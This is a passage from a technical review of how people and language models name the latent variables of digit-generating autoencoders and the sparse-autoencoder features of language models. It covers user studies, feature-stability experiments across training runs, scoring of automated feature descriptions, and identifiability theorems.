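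| β-TCVAE | 5 | 62% | 5.0 | 16.0 |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 5 | 73% | 3.4 | 6.3 |
| Autoencoder | 10 | 35% | 5.3 | 47.8 |
| β-TCVAE with labels | 10 | 71% | 4.4 | 7.6 |

Only the labelled model did clearly better than the autoencoder. With five variables, its advantage in error over time passes the strict significance threshold, but its advantage in completion does not (*p* = 0.0006). People solved more problems on average with the ordinary β-TCVAE than with the autoencoder, but the difference was less than three standard errors. Their error over time was no lower, because a few people did extremely badly with the β-TCVAE.

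The labelled model's success is also hard to credit to its style variables. The starting digit and the target come from random test images, so they belong to different classes in about nine questions out of ten. Participants can fix this with a button in the labelled model, but in the autoencoder they have to turn a 3 into a 7, for example, by moving sliders. All ten students in a separate think-aloud study mentioned how much it helped to choose the number. Buttons alone are not enough, since people solved only half of the questions for InfoGAN, which also had them. However, InfoGAN had learned its digit classes without labels and separated them imperfectly. To test the sliders for slant and thickness, a study could give every model the digit label or use only targets of the same class as the starting digit.

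Doubling the number of variables from five to ten hurt the autoencoder much more than the labelled model. With the autoencoder, the median number of questions solved fell from three out of seven to one, and error over time tripled. With the labelled model, the median rose from five to six. The names participants gave the labelled model's ten sliders suggest why. Four attracted notes such as "nothing", "ignore" and "little", so people were really working with about six. A β-TCVAE keeps the VAE's KL penalty, which can leave variables unused, while an autoencoder can spread the image over all ten. Participants still found the larger labelled model harder to understand. Asked whether they understood what many of the variables meant, they gave it 2.4 out of 5, compared with 3.6 for the five-variable version and 1.4 for the five-variable autoencoder.

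### The names people gave

In the think-aloud study, each student worked with the autoencoder, the β-TCVAE and the labelled model. Five students used versions with five variables, and five used versions with ten. They could type a name next to each variable's slider. On average, only 20% of students named a given autoencoder variable, but every student named at least one variable in each of the other two models.

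Some of the names the students gave independently agree well. For one slider on the five-variable labelled model, they wrote "ccw" (counterclockwise), "LR Skew", "Rotation", "rotate" and "skew rotate cw/ccw". They all saw the digit lean but differed on whether to call it skew or rotation, and the researchers' own names have the same ambiguity. On the ten-variable version, all five students named one slider "thick" or "thickness".

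Other sliders are less clear. Students called the fourth variable of the five-variable labelled model "thickness", "Wide", "width" and "horiz thickness somewhat". One student called the fifth "Thick", another "left" and a third "paint black". Perhaps the fourth slider both widens the digit and thickens its strokes, and each student noticed one effect.

People gave the β-TCVAE's variables names such as "3-5-6", "0-1" and "6-7", which describe one digit turning into another. These are reasonable descriptions of entangled variables, so a variable that people can name doesn't necessarily control only one thing. Conversely, one student felt able to understand what certain sliders of this model did but had no agreed word for it.

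### Who dropped out, and what counted as a match

For the online MNIST study, Ross and colleagues kept only people who had solved at least one of the seven questions. They had noticed that some participants never realised they could press the digit buttons, and they wanted to remove people who gave up completely. They needed 156 people to get 105 who qualified. The share who qualified was 88% for the ten-variable labelled model and 42% for the ten-variable autoencoder.

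The exclusions make the hardest model look better than it was. Everyone excluded had solved nothing, so counting them would lower the autoencoder's completion rate from 35% to about 15% (0.42 × 35%) and the labelled model's from 71% to about 62%. The exclusions therefore narrowed the gap between the two models, but they make the individual rates hard to trust because some of the people excluded may have been careless rather than confused.

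The definition of a match is more problematic. The program turns every pixel of the two digits black or white, then divides the number of pixels inked in both digits by the number inked in at least one. Ross and colleagues set the threshold at 75% after asking pilot participants when two digits were close enough. But eight of the ten students remarked that the percentage differed from their own sense of similarity.

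A 1 that is 20 pixels tall and 3 wide covers 60 pixels. If we shift it sideways by one pixel, the two versions share 40 pixels out of 80, a 50% match, and the participant fails. If we thicken it by one pixel instead, they share 60 out of 80, a 75% match, and the participant passes. A reader would probably think the shifted 1 is closer to the original than the thickened one. A crossbar again counts for little. A 7 with 90 pixels of ink is an 88% match for the same 7 with a 12-pixel crossbar, so a participant who knows which slider adds the crossbar may gain nothing from it.

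### Skill at matching and knowledge of meaning

A participant can also solve a question without knowing what any slider does. The students said that with the autoencoder, they moved one slider until the percentage stopped rising, did the same with the next, and then went through them all again. One said this took so little thought that they could hold a conversation at the same time. So a high completion rate might only mean that a particular model is easy to solve this way, without understanding the sliders.

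Ross and colleagues consider this possibility. A model that can draw only a few different digits gives its users fewer ways to go wrong, and the β-TCVAE had the largest reconstruction error on MNIST (25.4, against 15.5 for the autoencoder). They reply that people did better with the labelled model than with the β-TCVAE, even though the labelled model reconstructs digits better. That comparison is weak because only the labelled model has digit buttons. The Sinelines dataset gives a more convincing example. Its formula can draw every curve in the dataset perfectly, so it gives users the most ways to go wrong, yet people did best with it.

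How people moved the sliders is also evidence of understanding. When students understood a model, they started with the sliders they knew and moved each one in the right direction, often in a single pass. Online participants improved most consistently from their first questions to their last with the true models and the labelled model. With autoencoders they sometimes got worse, as if they were giving up. That difference would be hard to explain if everyone were searching blindly.

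Ross and colleagues found evidence that separated variables are easier to use, and that people who do well with a model generally feel that they understand it. They did not directly test whether that understanding is accurate. Such a test would ask people to predict what a slider will do to a new digit before they move it. One student who named the β-TCVAE's sliders worried that the names might be wrong.

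### Later studies with photographs

Traversals helped people more when they were part of the controls. In *GANSlider*, Dang, Mecke and Buschek (2022) gave 138 people a similar matching task with photographs of faces generated by StyleGAN2, a large GAN. The sliders followed the directions along which the model's internal values vary most, and the number of sliders rose from one to ten. In half of the tasks, each slider showed five preview images that were redrawn after every move, giving a traversal that started from the participant's current image instead of a fixed one.

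With previews, people made about 17% fewer moves, overshot the target less and chose their next slider more selectively instead of trying them in order. But there was no evidence that they finished faster or matched the target better, and they did not rate the sliders as significantly more interpretable. Dang and colleagues conclude that previews are not always enough for people to understand a variable.

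The number of sliders mattered more. Each additional slider raised the number of moves by an estimated 19% and cut the odds of a better interpretability rating by 34%. If the pattern holds across the range, going from three sliders to ten would reduce those odds to about a twentieth of what they were. The paper recommends three to five sliders for ordinary users. GIN's 22 variables for EMNIST would be far too many to show at once, though the local ones might be easier to manage if an interface showed only those that affect the current digit.

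Dang and colleagues also removed the percentage, because the earlier participants had sometimes relied on it and ignored the sliders. This prevents one kind of blind search, so the two studies' results are not directly comparable.

Li, Li and colleagues (2026) tried another way of choosing the controls in *LatentGandr*. The main directions of variation among lions may differ from those among foxes, so their program groups similar images and computes separate directions for each group. Fifteen students recreated six animal pictures with this interface and six with GANSlider's. They were about equally accurate with both, but needed more moves and more time with the new one. With both interfaces, they found it somewhat unclear what each slider controlled, especially when one slider changed several features or two sliders overlapped. As in the MNIST study, some images looked closer to the target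 even though their measured distance from it was larger.

Participants in both studies asked for labels. Of the 78 people who suggested improvements to GANSlider, 35% wanted names on the sliders. Neither study tested whether names would help.

Other recent studies with human judges address different questions. In *ELROND* (2026), 40 people compared sets of generated images for usefulness, diversity and creativity, so the results do not show whether they could tell what any direction meant. *ScoreDial* (2026) describes a control built from people's ratings, so its meaning is fixed in advance. Fifteen raters scored 40 images for each of two properties without seeing the requested value. Their scores closely followed the requested values, with rank correlations of 0.83 for how slip-resistant a tyre looks and 0.86 for how translucent a piece of soap looks.

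Blind ratings like these could help measure digit properties that the Morpho-MNIST program does not, such as the size of a lower loop, because raters could score them without knowing which latent variable had changed.

In *Typographers in the Loop*, Issak, Kakkar and colleagues (2025) trained a β-VAE with 16 latent variables on the digits 0 to 9 in about 2,990 typefaces. They hope typographers will find attributes in the model that the standard classification of typefaces lacks. They show random samples and reconstructions, which do not isolate single variables, and they report no user test. Typefaces would suit a user test because typographers already have precise words for the shapes of digits.

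### Letting a language model do the naming

Researchers still mostly name such variables themselves. For example, *A Controllable Appearance Representation for Flexible Transfer and Editing* (2025) examines traversals of a model trained on images of materials and labels its six variables as lightness, two kinds of hue, two lighting directions and gloss.

*LatentExplainer* (Zhu, Choi and colleagues, 2024) uses language models that can also read images, including GPT-4o, to describe what latent variables change. The program moves one latent variable from −3 to 3 in five steps, from each of two starting points. It then prompts the language model several times to describe the pattern of change in a sentence or to answer "No clear explanation". If the answers differ too much, the program reports that there is no clear explanation. Otherwise, it keeps the answer most similar to the rest.

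Zhu and colleagues tested this on dSprites, pictures of simple 3D shapes and photographs, but not on handwriting. The scores measure how much the program's wording overlaps with three students' descriptions of the same images. On a β-TCVAE trained on dSprites, GPT-4o alone scored 16 out of 100 on a measure based on the longest sequence of words in common, and 37 with the full method. Two people describing the same row would also choose different words, so it is hard to judge how good 37 is. The language models in the study are now several generations old.

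Most of the improvement comes from a hint. The program tells the language model that both rows show the same pattern of change despite other variations. When Zhu and colleagues left out the hint, the score fell back to 19. The hint is true if the latent variable is disentangled, but that is often what a researcher wants to find out. If a variable thickens a 1 but turns a 3 into an 8, the hint encourages the language model to look for something common to both rows, such as "more ink", and overlook the difference.

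Agreement between repeated answers is also a weak check. If a variable makes digits both thicker and taller, a language model might output "thickness" every time. Zhu and colleagues chose the cutoff for "no clear explanation" that best matched whether at least two of the three students had seen a pattern, and they chose it on the same datasets they used for testing. The program was therefore tuned to match people who name variables by eye, including any mistakes those people share.

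The true factors of dSprites are known, so one could compare the generated names with them instead. For handwriting, one could use the matching task, giving one group of participants sliders with the generated names and another group the same sliders without names. People should match digits faster with a name if it is right, and will probably choose the wrong slider if it is wrong.

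## The same question in language models: features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers also try to name the internal variables of large language models, but there are thousands of them. A language model processes text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and each layer turns every token into a long list of numbers called an activation. In GPT-2 Small, a 2019 model from OpenAI, the list has 768 numbers. Reading these lists directly rarely works, because a single neuron often responds to several unrelated subjects. Researchers therefore train a second network, a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite each activation in terms of new variables called features, and they hope that each feature will have one meaning.

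### Rebuilding an activation from a few directions

The autoencoders for digits squeeze 784 pixels into perhaps ten latent variables. A sparse autoencoder usually has more latent variables than its input has numbers, but training keeps most of them at zero for any one token. Its decoder is a weighted sum:

activation ≈ *b* + *f*₁*d*₁ + *f*₂*d*₂ + *f*₃*d*₃ + …

Each feature has a fixed direction *d*, a list of 768 numbers for GPT-2 Small, and a strength *f*, which varies from token to token. The constant *b* is the same for all tokens. The directions together form the dictionary. Training minimises the squared error of the rebuilt activation. To keep most strengths at zero, the ReLU version adds a penalty on their sum, while the TopK version keeps the *k* largest and sets the rest to zero. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask, Bussmann and colleagues (2025)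 studied eight autoencoders for GPT-2 Small with dictionaries of 768 to 98,304 directions. In each one, an average of between 35 and 44 features were active per token.

Rotated variables can score equally well in training, which leaves slant and thickness undetermined, but sparsity can break this tie. Suppose a token uses feature 1 at strength 2 and doesn't use feature 2. If we rotate the two directions by 45°, the same activation needs both features at strength 1.41. The sum of strengths rises from 2 to 2.83, so a penalty on this sum favors the original pair, provided that each feature often occurs without the other.

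Another advantage of the weighted sum is that raising a feature by one unit changes the activation in the same way whatever the other features are, whereas changing a digit variable may affect a 3 differently from a 0. The later layers of the language model are not linear, though, so the feature's effect on the output can still depend on the rest of the text.

### Training the same autoencoder twice

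If sparsity determined the features, two autoencoders trained on the same activations would find the same ones. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) tested this on one layer of Pythia-160M, a small open language model. Paulo and Belrose trained two autoencoders, each with 32,768 latent variables, on the same 8 billion tokens in the same order. Only the random starting weights differed.

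Features have no fixed order, so a program paired each feature of the first autoencoder with one of the second, making the average cosine similarity between paired directions as high as possible. Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. The encoder also has a direction for each feature, which it uses to detect the feature in an activation. Paulo and Belrose counted a feature as shared if it had the same partner whether features were paired by encoder or decoder directions, with a similarity of at least 0.7 in both cases.

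By this count, the two autoencoders shared 42% of their features. For autoencoders with about 131,000 latent variables trained on Llama 3 8B, a larger model from Meta, the share was 30%. Paulo and Belrose then trained seven more autoencoders on Pythia, and about 35% of the features in a typical autoencoder still had no counterpart in any of the other eight.

Two random directions in 768 dimensions usually have a cosine similarity within 0.1 of zero, so a similarity of 0.7 is far beyond chance. But an equal mixture of two perpendicular features has a similarity of 0.707 with each of them, so it would barely count as a match for both. This probably inflates the count only a little, because most pairs were either very similar or clearly different.

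Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) trained 96 TopK autoencoders on GPT-2 in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, each with 16,384 latent variables, 64 of them active for each token. Under their looser rule, a feature reappears in another run if any decoder direction there has a similarity of at least 0.7 to its own. About 52% of the features reappeared in at least 95% of the other runs, and about 10% reappeared in at most 5%.

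The unstable features differ individually from run to run, but together they occupy a limited region of the activation space that is much the same in every run. This seems analogous to digit models that learn the same plane of slant and thickness but with different axes.

Gerasimov and colleagues reproduced the effect with 100 known directions in 32 dimensions. They chose 80 freely and confined the other 20 to a single plane. The autoencoders recovered the 80 almost perfectly, but the features for the other 20 reappeared only about a quarter of the time. Two directions on either side of a point in a plane are enough to rebuild the point, so a crowded plane allows many solutions that are about equally sparse. The researchers caution that this mechanism may not explain every unstable feature in a real model.

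The unstable features also matter less. Removing them hardly affected the reconstruction or GPT-2's prediction of the next token, while removing far fewer stable features did much more damage.

### Methods that agree with themselves

Song, Muhamed and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, reply that researchers can get consistent features if they choose the method well. They measure consistency by the average cosine similarity of the paired features, and a TopK autoencoder with 16,384 latent variables reached 0.80 on Pythia-160M. This figure is not comparable with the 42% above. If 60% of the pairs matched perfectly and the rest had a similarity of 0.5, the average would be 0.80, but only 60% would count as shared. Song and colleagues also picked the settings that gave the highest consistency, which is a fair way to show what is attainable but makes 0.80 a best case.

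Consistency depended strongly on how common a feature was. The rarest features, active at most 2.4 times per million tokens, had an average similarity of 0.51 between runs, while the most common ones averaged 0.96.

The studies disagree about which method is best. Song and colleagues found TopK more consistent than ReLU, whose dictionary had more features that were almost never active. Paulo and Belrose found the opposite, and so did Gerasimov and colleagues, who compared several methods on GPT-2:

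| Method | Active features per token | Variance explained | Features in at least 95% of runs | Features in at most 5% of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | 62 | 83% | 81% | 0.3% |
| HierarchicalTopK | 64 | 88% | 72% | 3% |
| JumpReLU | 58 | 88% | 62% | 3% |
| TopK | 64 | 89% | 52% | 10% |

HierarchicalTopK trains one dictionary for several values of *k*, and JumpReLU learns a separate threshold for each feature. The ReLU version was by far the most stable but reconstructed the activations least accurately. Stability alone is weak evidence that the features are right, because a method with a built-in preference, such as varimax, can give the same answer every time.

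Training on more data reduces the disagreement between runs but does not eliminate it. Ghosh, Mathai and colleagues (2026), in *Diminishing Returns of Data in Sparse Autoencoders*, compared autoencoders trained on 5, 25 and 50 million tokens with one trained on 500 million, using activations from Google's Gemma-2-2B. With a variant of TopK, the share of features that met Paulo and Belrose's criterion was 2% at 5 million tokens, 17% at 25 million and 29% at 50 million. Reconstruction came close to that of the 500-million-token run much earlier. Gerasimov and colleagues trained for up to 10 billion tokens, and the share of unstable features levelled off at about 8%.

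### Larger dictionaries

The size of the dictionary affects what each feature means, as the number of values did for JointVAE's digit type. Leask and colleagues describe an earlier case in which a small dictionary had one feature for base64, a way of writing data as letters and digits. A larger dictionary had three features, one each for the letters, the digits and encoded text.

To test whether larger dictionaries only divide features more finely, Leask and colleagues moved single features from a larger autoencoder into a smaller one. They found some features that improved the reconstruction, which meant the smaller dictionary had been missing something, and others that made it worse because they duplicated what was already there. Of the 1,536 features in one GPT-2 dictionary, 657 had no close match in the dictionary of 768. One of these 657 responded to the phrase "make sure", and its nearest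 neighbours in the smaller dictionary had a similarity of only about 0.3.

The reconstruction error fell from 2.72 with 768 features to 1.21 with 49,152 and 1.14 with 98,304. Because it was still falling at the largest size, it does not identify a correct number of features.

Sparsity can also favour combined features over simple ones. Leask and colleagues give the example of shapes with three possible colours and three possible outlines. A dictionary of six features can describe them all, but each shape needs two active features, such as "blue" and "square". A dictionary of nine features, one for each combination, is sparser because each shape needs only one active feature, although most people would call colour and outline the real factors.

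To look for such combinations, Leask and colleagues trained a small autoencoder on the feature directions of a dictionary with 49,152 features. The small autoencoder had 2,304 features and used about four to rebuild each direction. The direction for Albert Einstein broke down into features for science, famous people, Germany, space, electricity and words beginning with a capital E. Overall, the small autoencoder explained 55% of the variance in the directions, so these combinations only partly account for them.

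Leask and colleagues conclude that no dictionary size gives a unique and complete list of indivisible features, and that researchers should choose the size to suit the task. GIN's two width variables raised the same difficulty on a smaller scale.

### Names written and scored by a language model

A person naming 16,384 features at one minute each would need about 270 hours, so researchers usually have a language model do it. A program collects passages in which a feature is active and prompts the language model to describe what they have in common. The program then gives a language model the description and new passages, and scores the description by how well the model picks out the passages in which the feature is active.

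Paulo and Belrose used 100 active and 100 inactive passages for each feature. A description's score was the fraction of these passages that the language model sorted correctly. The average across features was 0.72, equivalent to 144 of the 200 passages, while guessing would give about 0.5. A quarter of the descriptions scored above 0.8 and a quarter below 0.62.

A good score is weak evidence of recovery. One feature in Paulo and Belrose's first autoencoder responded to abbreviated country names in citations of US Supreme Court cases. Its description scored 0.87, but its partner in the second autoencoder had a similarity to it of about 0.1 and a description about characters inside longer words. As a stricter control, Gerasimov and colleagues trained autoencoders on a GPT-2 with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. Hardly any features were stable across runs, but the descriptions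 could still score highly, so the scores alone would not have revealed that the network was untrained.

Feature descriptions carry some information about stability. Song and colleagues had a language model rate, from 1 to 10, how similar the descriptions of two paired features were. Pairs with a direction similarity above 0.58 averaged 8.3, and the least similar pairs averaged 1.7. In Gerasimov and colleagues' study, 39% of the descriptions of unstable features mentioned substrings, compared with 11% for stable ones. Given only a description, GPT-5 judged with 88% accuracy whether the feature was stable.

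Some of these tests are easy to pass for the wrong reason. Leask and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini descriptions of a feature's pieces and asked it to pick the feature's description from five candidates. It chose correctly 73% of the time, against 20% for guessing. But the four wrong candidates were random features, so a shared subject such as science would often be enough to identify the Einstein feature. Ross and colleagues' quiz had a similar weakness.

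### Changing a feature

Scoring a description tests how well it predicts when a feature is active, which depends on the encoder. To change the model's behaviour, a researcher needs to know the effect of changing the feature's strength, which depends on the decoder and every later layer. A description can be right about when a feature is active but wrong about the effect of changing it, as happened with the thickness of the eight-pixel 1.

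Ghosh and colleagues ran four tests of this kind from SAEBench, a standard collection for sparse autoencoders:

- One sets the features linked to a misleading clue to zero and checks whether a classifier stops relying on the clue.
- One removes the features of a single class and checks whether only that class suffers.
- One, called RAVEL, tries to change one attribute of something while leaving its other attributes alone. For a city, this could mean changing the country but not the language.
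- One suppresses the features of a subject and checks whether the language model loses that knowledge and keeps the rest.

These come closest to the measurement test for digits, and they share its limit, since a feature can change something that nobody checked.

Autoencoders can pass these tests without finding the same features, much as stroke thickness could be measured without being recovered. After 5 million tokens, only 2% of the features matched strictly, yet scores on the single-class test were close to those of the 500-million-token autoencoder. With a ReLU autoencoder of 16,384 features, the RAVEL score was 0.657 after 5 million tokens and 0.641 after 500 million.

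Another approach is to choose the concepts in advance, as Castro and colleagues did when they added swellings and fractures to digits. *A Unifying Perspective on Language Model Representations* (2026) defines its true concepts as pairs of a grammatical position and a word, such as "actor" as the subject of a sentence. Ordinary TopK autoencoders rebuilt the activations well but matched these concepts less closely than autoencoders that received the concepts during training. As with the anchored models of rotated digits, much of the closer match came from the extra information.

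### When a representation is unique

The studies of random seeds keep the language model fixed and retrain only the autoencoder. Two language models trained from different starting weights might have different activations. *Statistical and Structural Identifiability in Representation Learning* (Nelson, Fumero and colleagues, 2026) gives conditions under which their activations would be nearly the same.

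"Identifiable" can mean two things. A representation is statistically identifiable if every perfectly trained model learns the same one, apart from a simple change such as a rotation. It is structurally identifiable if it also matches the variables that produced the data. Agreement between training runs is evidence for statistical identifiability, but the recovery test requires structural identifiability.

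Their main theorem splits a network into an encoder, up to the layer of interest, and a decoder, which covers the rest. Suppose that the data determine the network's final output. Then some rotation, possibly with a reflection and a shift, brings the representations of two perfectly trained models to within a distance

ε = *c* Δ √(2*L* + *L*²)

where *c* and Δ do not depend on the model, and *L* limits how much the decoder distorts small distances. If *L* is 0.1, distances grow or shrink by about 10% at most, and the square root is 0.46. If *L* is 0.01, it is 0.14. Cutting the distortion tenfold therefore reduces the error only about threefold.

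Nelson and colleagues tested this on MNIST. They trained pairs of autoencoders from different starting weights and varied a setting that limits how much the decoder can stretch. With less stretching, the paired models agreed better after rotation. But an unknown rotation leaves slant and thickness mixed, so two digit models could agree in this sense without either having a variable for slant.

To remove the rotation, they applied independent component analysis to two Pythia-160M models from different training runs. When the variables could only be reordered, the average difference between the two representations was 0.219 of their diameter. The best rotation and rescaling, found by comparing the models directly, reduced this to 0.150. Independent component analysis, which works on each model separately, reduced it to 0.202, a quarter of the possible improvement. On image models that learn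 to fill in hidden patches, it achieved nearly 60% of the possible improvement.

Structural identifiability needs stronger assumptions. The true factors must be independent and not normally distributed, the process that turns them into data must nearly preserve distances, and the model must reconstruct the data perfectly. Nelson and colleagues illustrate the condition on distances with a white square sliding across a frame, where each step changes the same number of pixels. Handwriting fits less well, because widening changes a 0 much more than a 1. For text, it is hard to say what the true factors are, let alone how distances between them should compare with distances between sentences. The researchers acknowledge that even the condition on the decoder is hard to test, and their theorems assume unlimited data and perfect training.

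On four image datasets with known factors, an ordinary autoencoder followed by independent component analysis scored 0.65 on a measure of the degree to which each variable carried a single factor. The autoencoder alone scored 0.39, and a β-VAE scored 0.59. However, the models were selected using the true factors.

For sparse autoencoders, Song and colleagues adapt a theorem that depends on sparsity. The theorem assumes that every activation is an exact sum of at most *k* directions, and that different sums of this kind never give the same activation. Under these assumptions, a suitable set of activations determines the dictionary, apart from the order and scale of its directions. With *d* features, the theorem uses *k* × C(*d*, *k*)² activations, where C(*d*, *k*) is the number of ways to choose *k* features from *d*.

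In an artificial test with 16 features, three active at a time, this number is 3 × 560², or about 941,000. Song and colleagues used 50,000 examples, and TopK still matched the true directions with an average similarity of 0.97. The theorem therefore requires more examples than necessary, as GIN's theorem did in its artificial test. But for 16,384 features with 64 active, the number has more than 360 digits, and real autoencoders also reconstruct their inputs imperfectly, so this theorem cannot explain the 0.80 on Pythia. *Taming Polysemanticity in LLMs* (2025) proves uniqueness under other conditions, which require few features in each data point and at least as many data points as features.

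Another artificial test shows how the wrong dictionary size affects agreement. With 160 latent variables for 80 true features, the best-matching half of the dictionary had a similarity of 0.95 to the true features, but two runs agreed only at 0.77. The other half had no true features left to match, so it could differ from run to run. With 80 latent variables for 800 true features, both figures fell, to 0.75 and 0.60. Nobody knows the true number of features in a real language model. *Toward Identifiable Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) notes that researchers can't evaluate whether a dictionary recovers the true concepts without access to them, but they can check stability between runs.

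### What digits have that text lacks

A program can measure the thickness of a stroke in pixels, whichever model drew it. It can also test for some language features by searching a passage for a percent sign or a word beginning with R. But simple surface patterns like these are more typical of the unstable features. The stable ones more often concern phrases, grammatical roles or broad subjects, so a researcher needs people or another language model to judge each passage, and the measurement then depends partly on how the judge understands the concept.

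Traversals are also harder to read in language models. Five images in a row show at a glance that a 3 is leaning further. Raising a language feature in five steps produces five pieces of text or five sets of next-token probabilities, and the change may depend on the prompt. One person can look through GIN's 22 variables in an afternoon, but a machine has to do most of the reading for a dictionary of 16,384 features.

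Language models are easier to study in one respect. Researchers can inspect every step by which a model turns an activation into its next word, whereas nobody recorded how the writers of the NIST forms moved their hands. Researchers can also remove a feature and see what changes, or alter the model itself. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) describes retraining a language model together with its autoencoder while pushing the feature directions to be nearly perpendicular, which makes the features easier to determine uniquely. Those features belong to the retrained model, though, and the original may have computed its answers differently.
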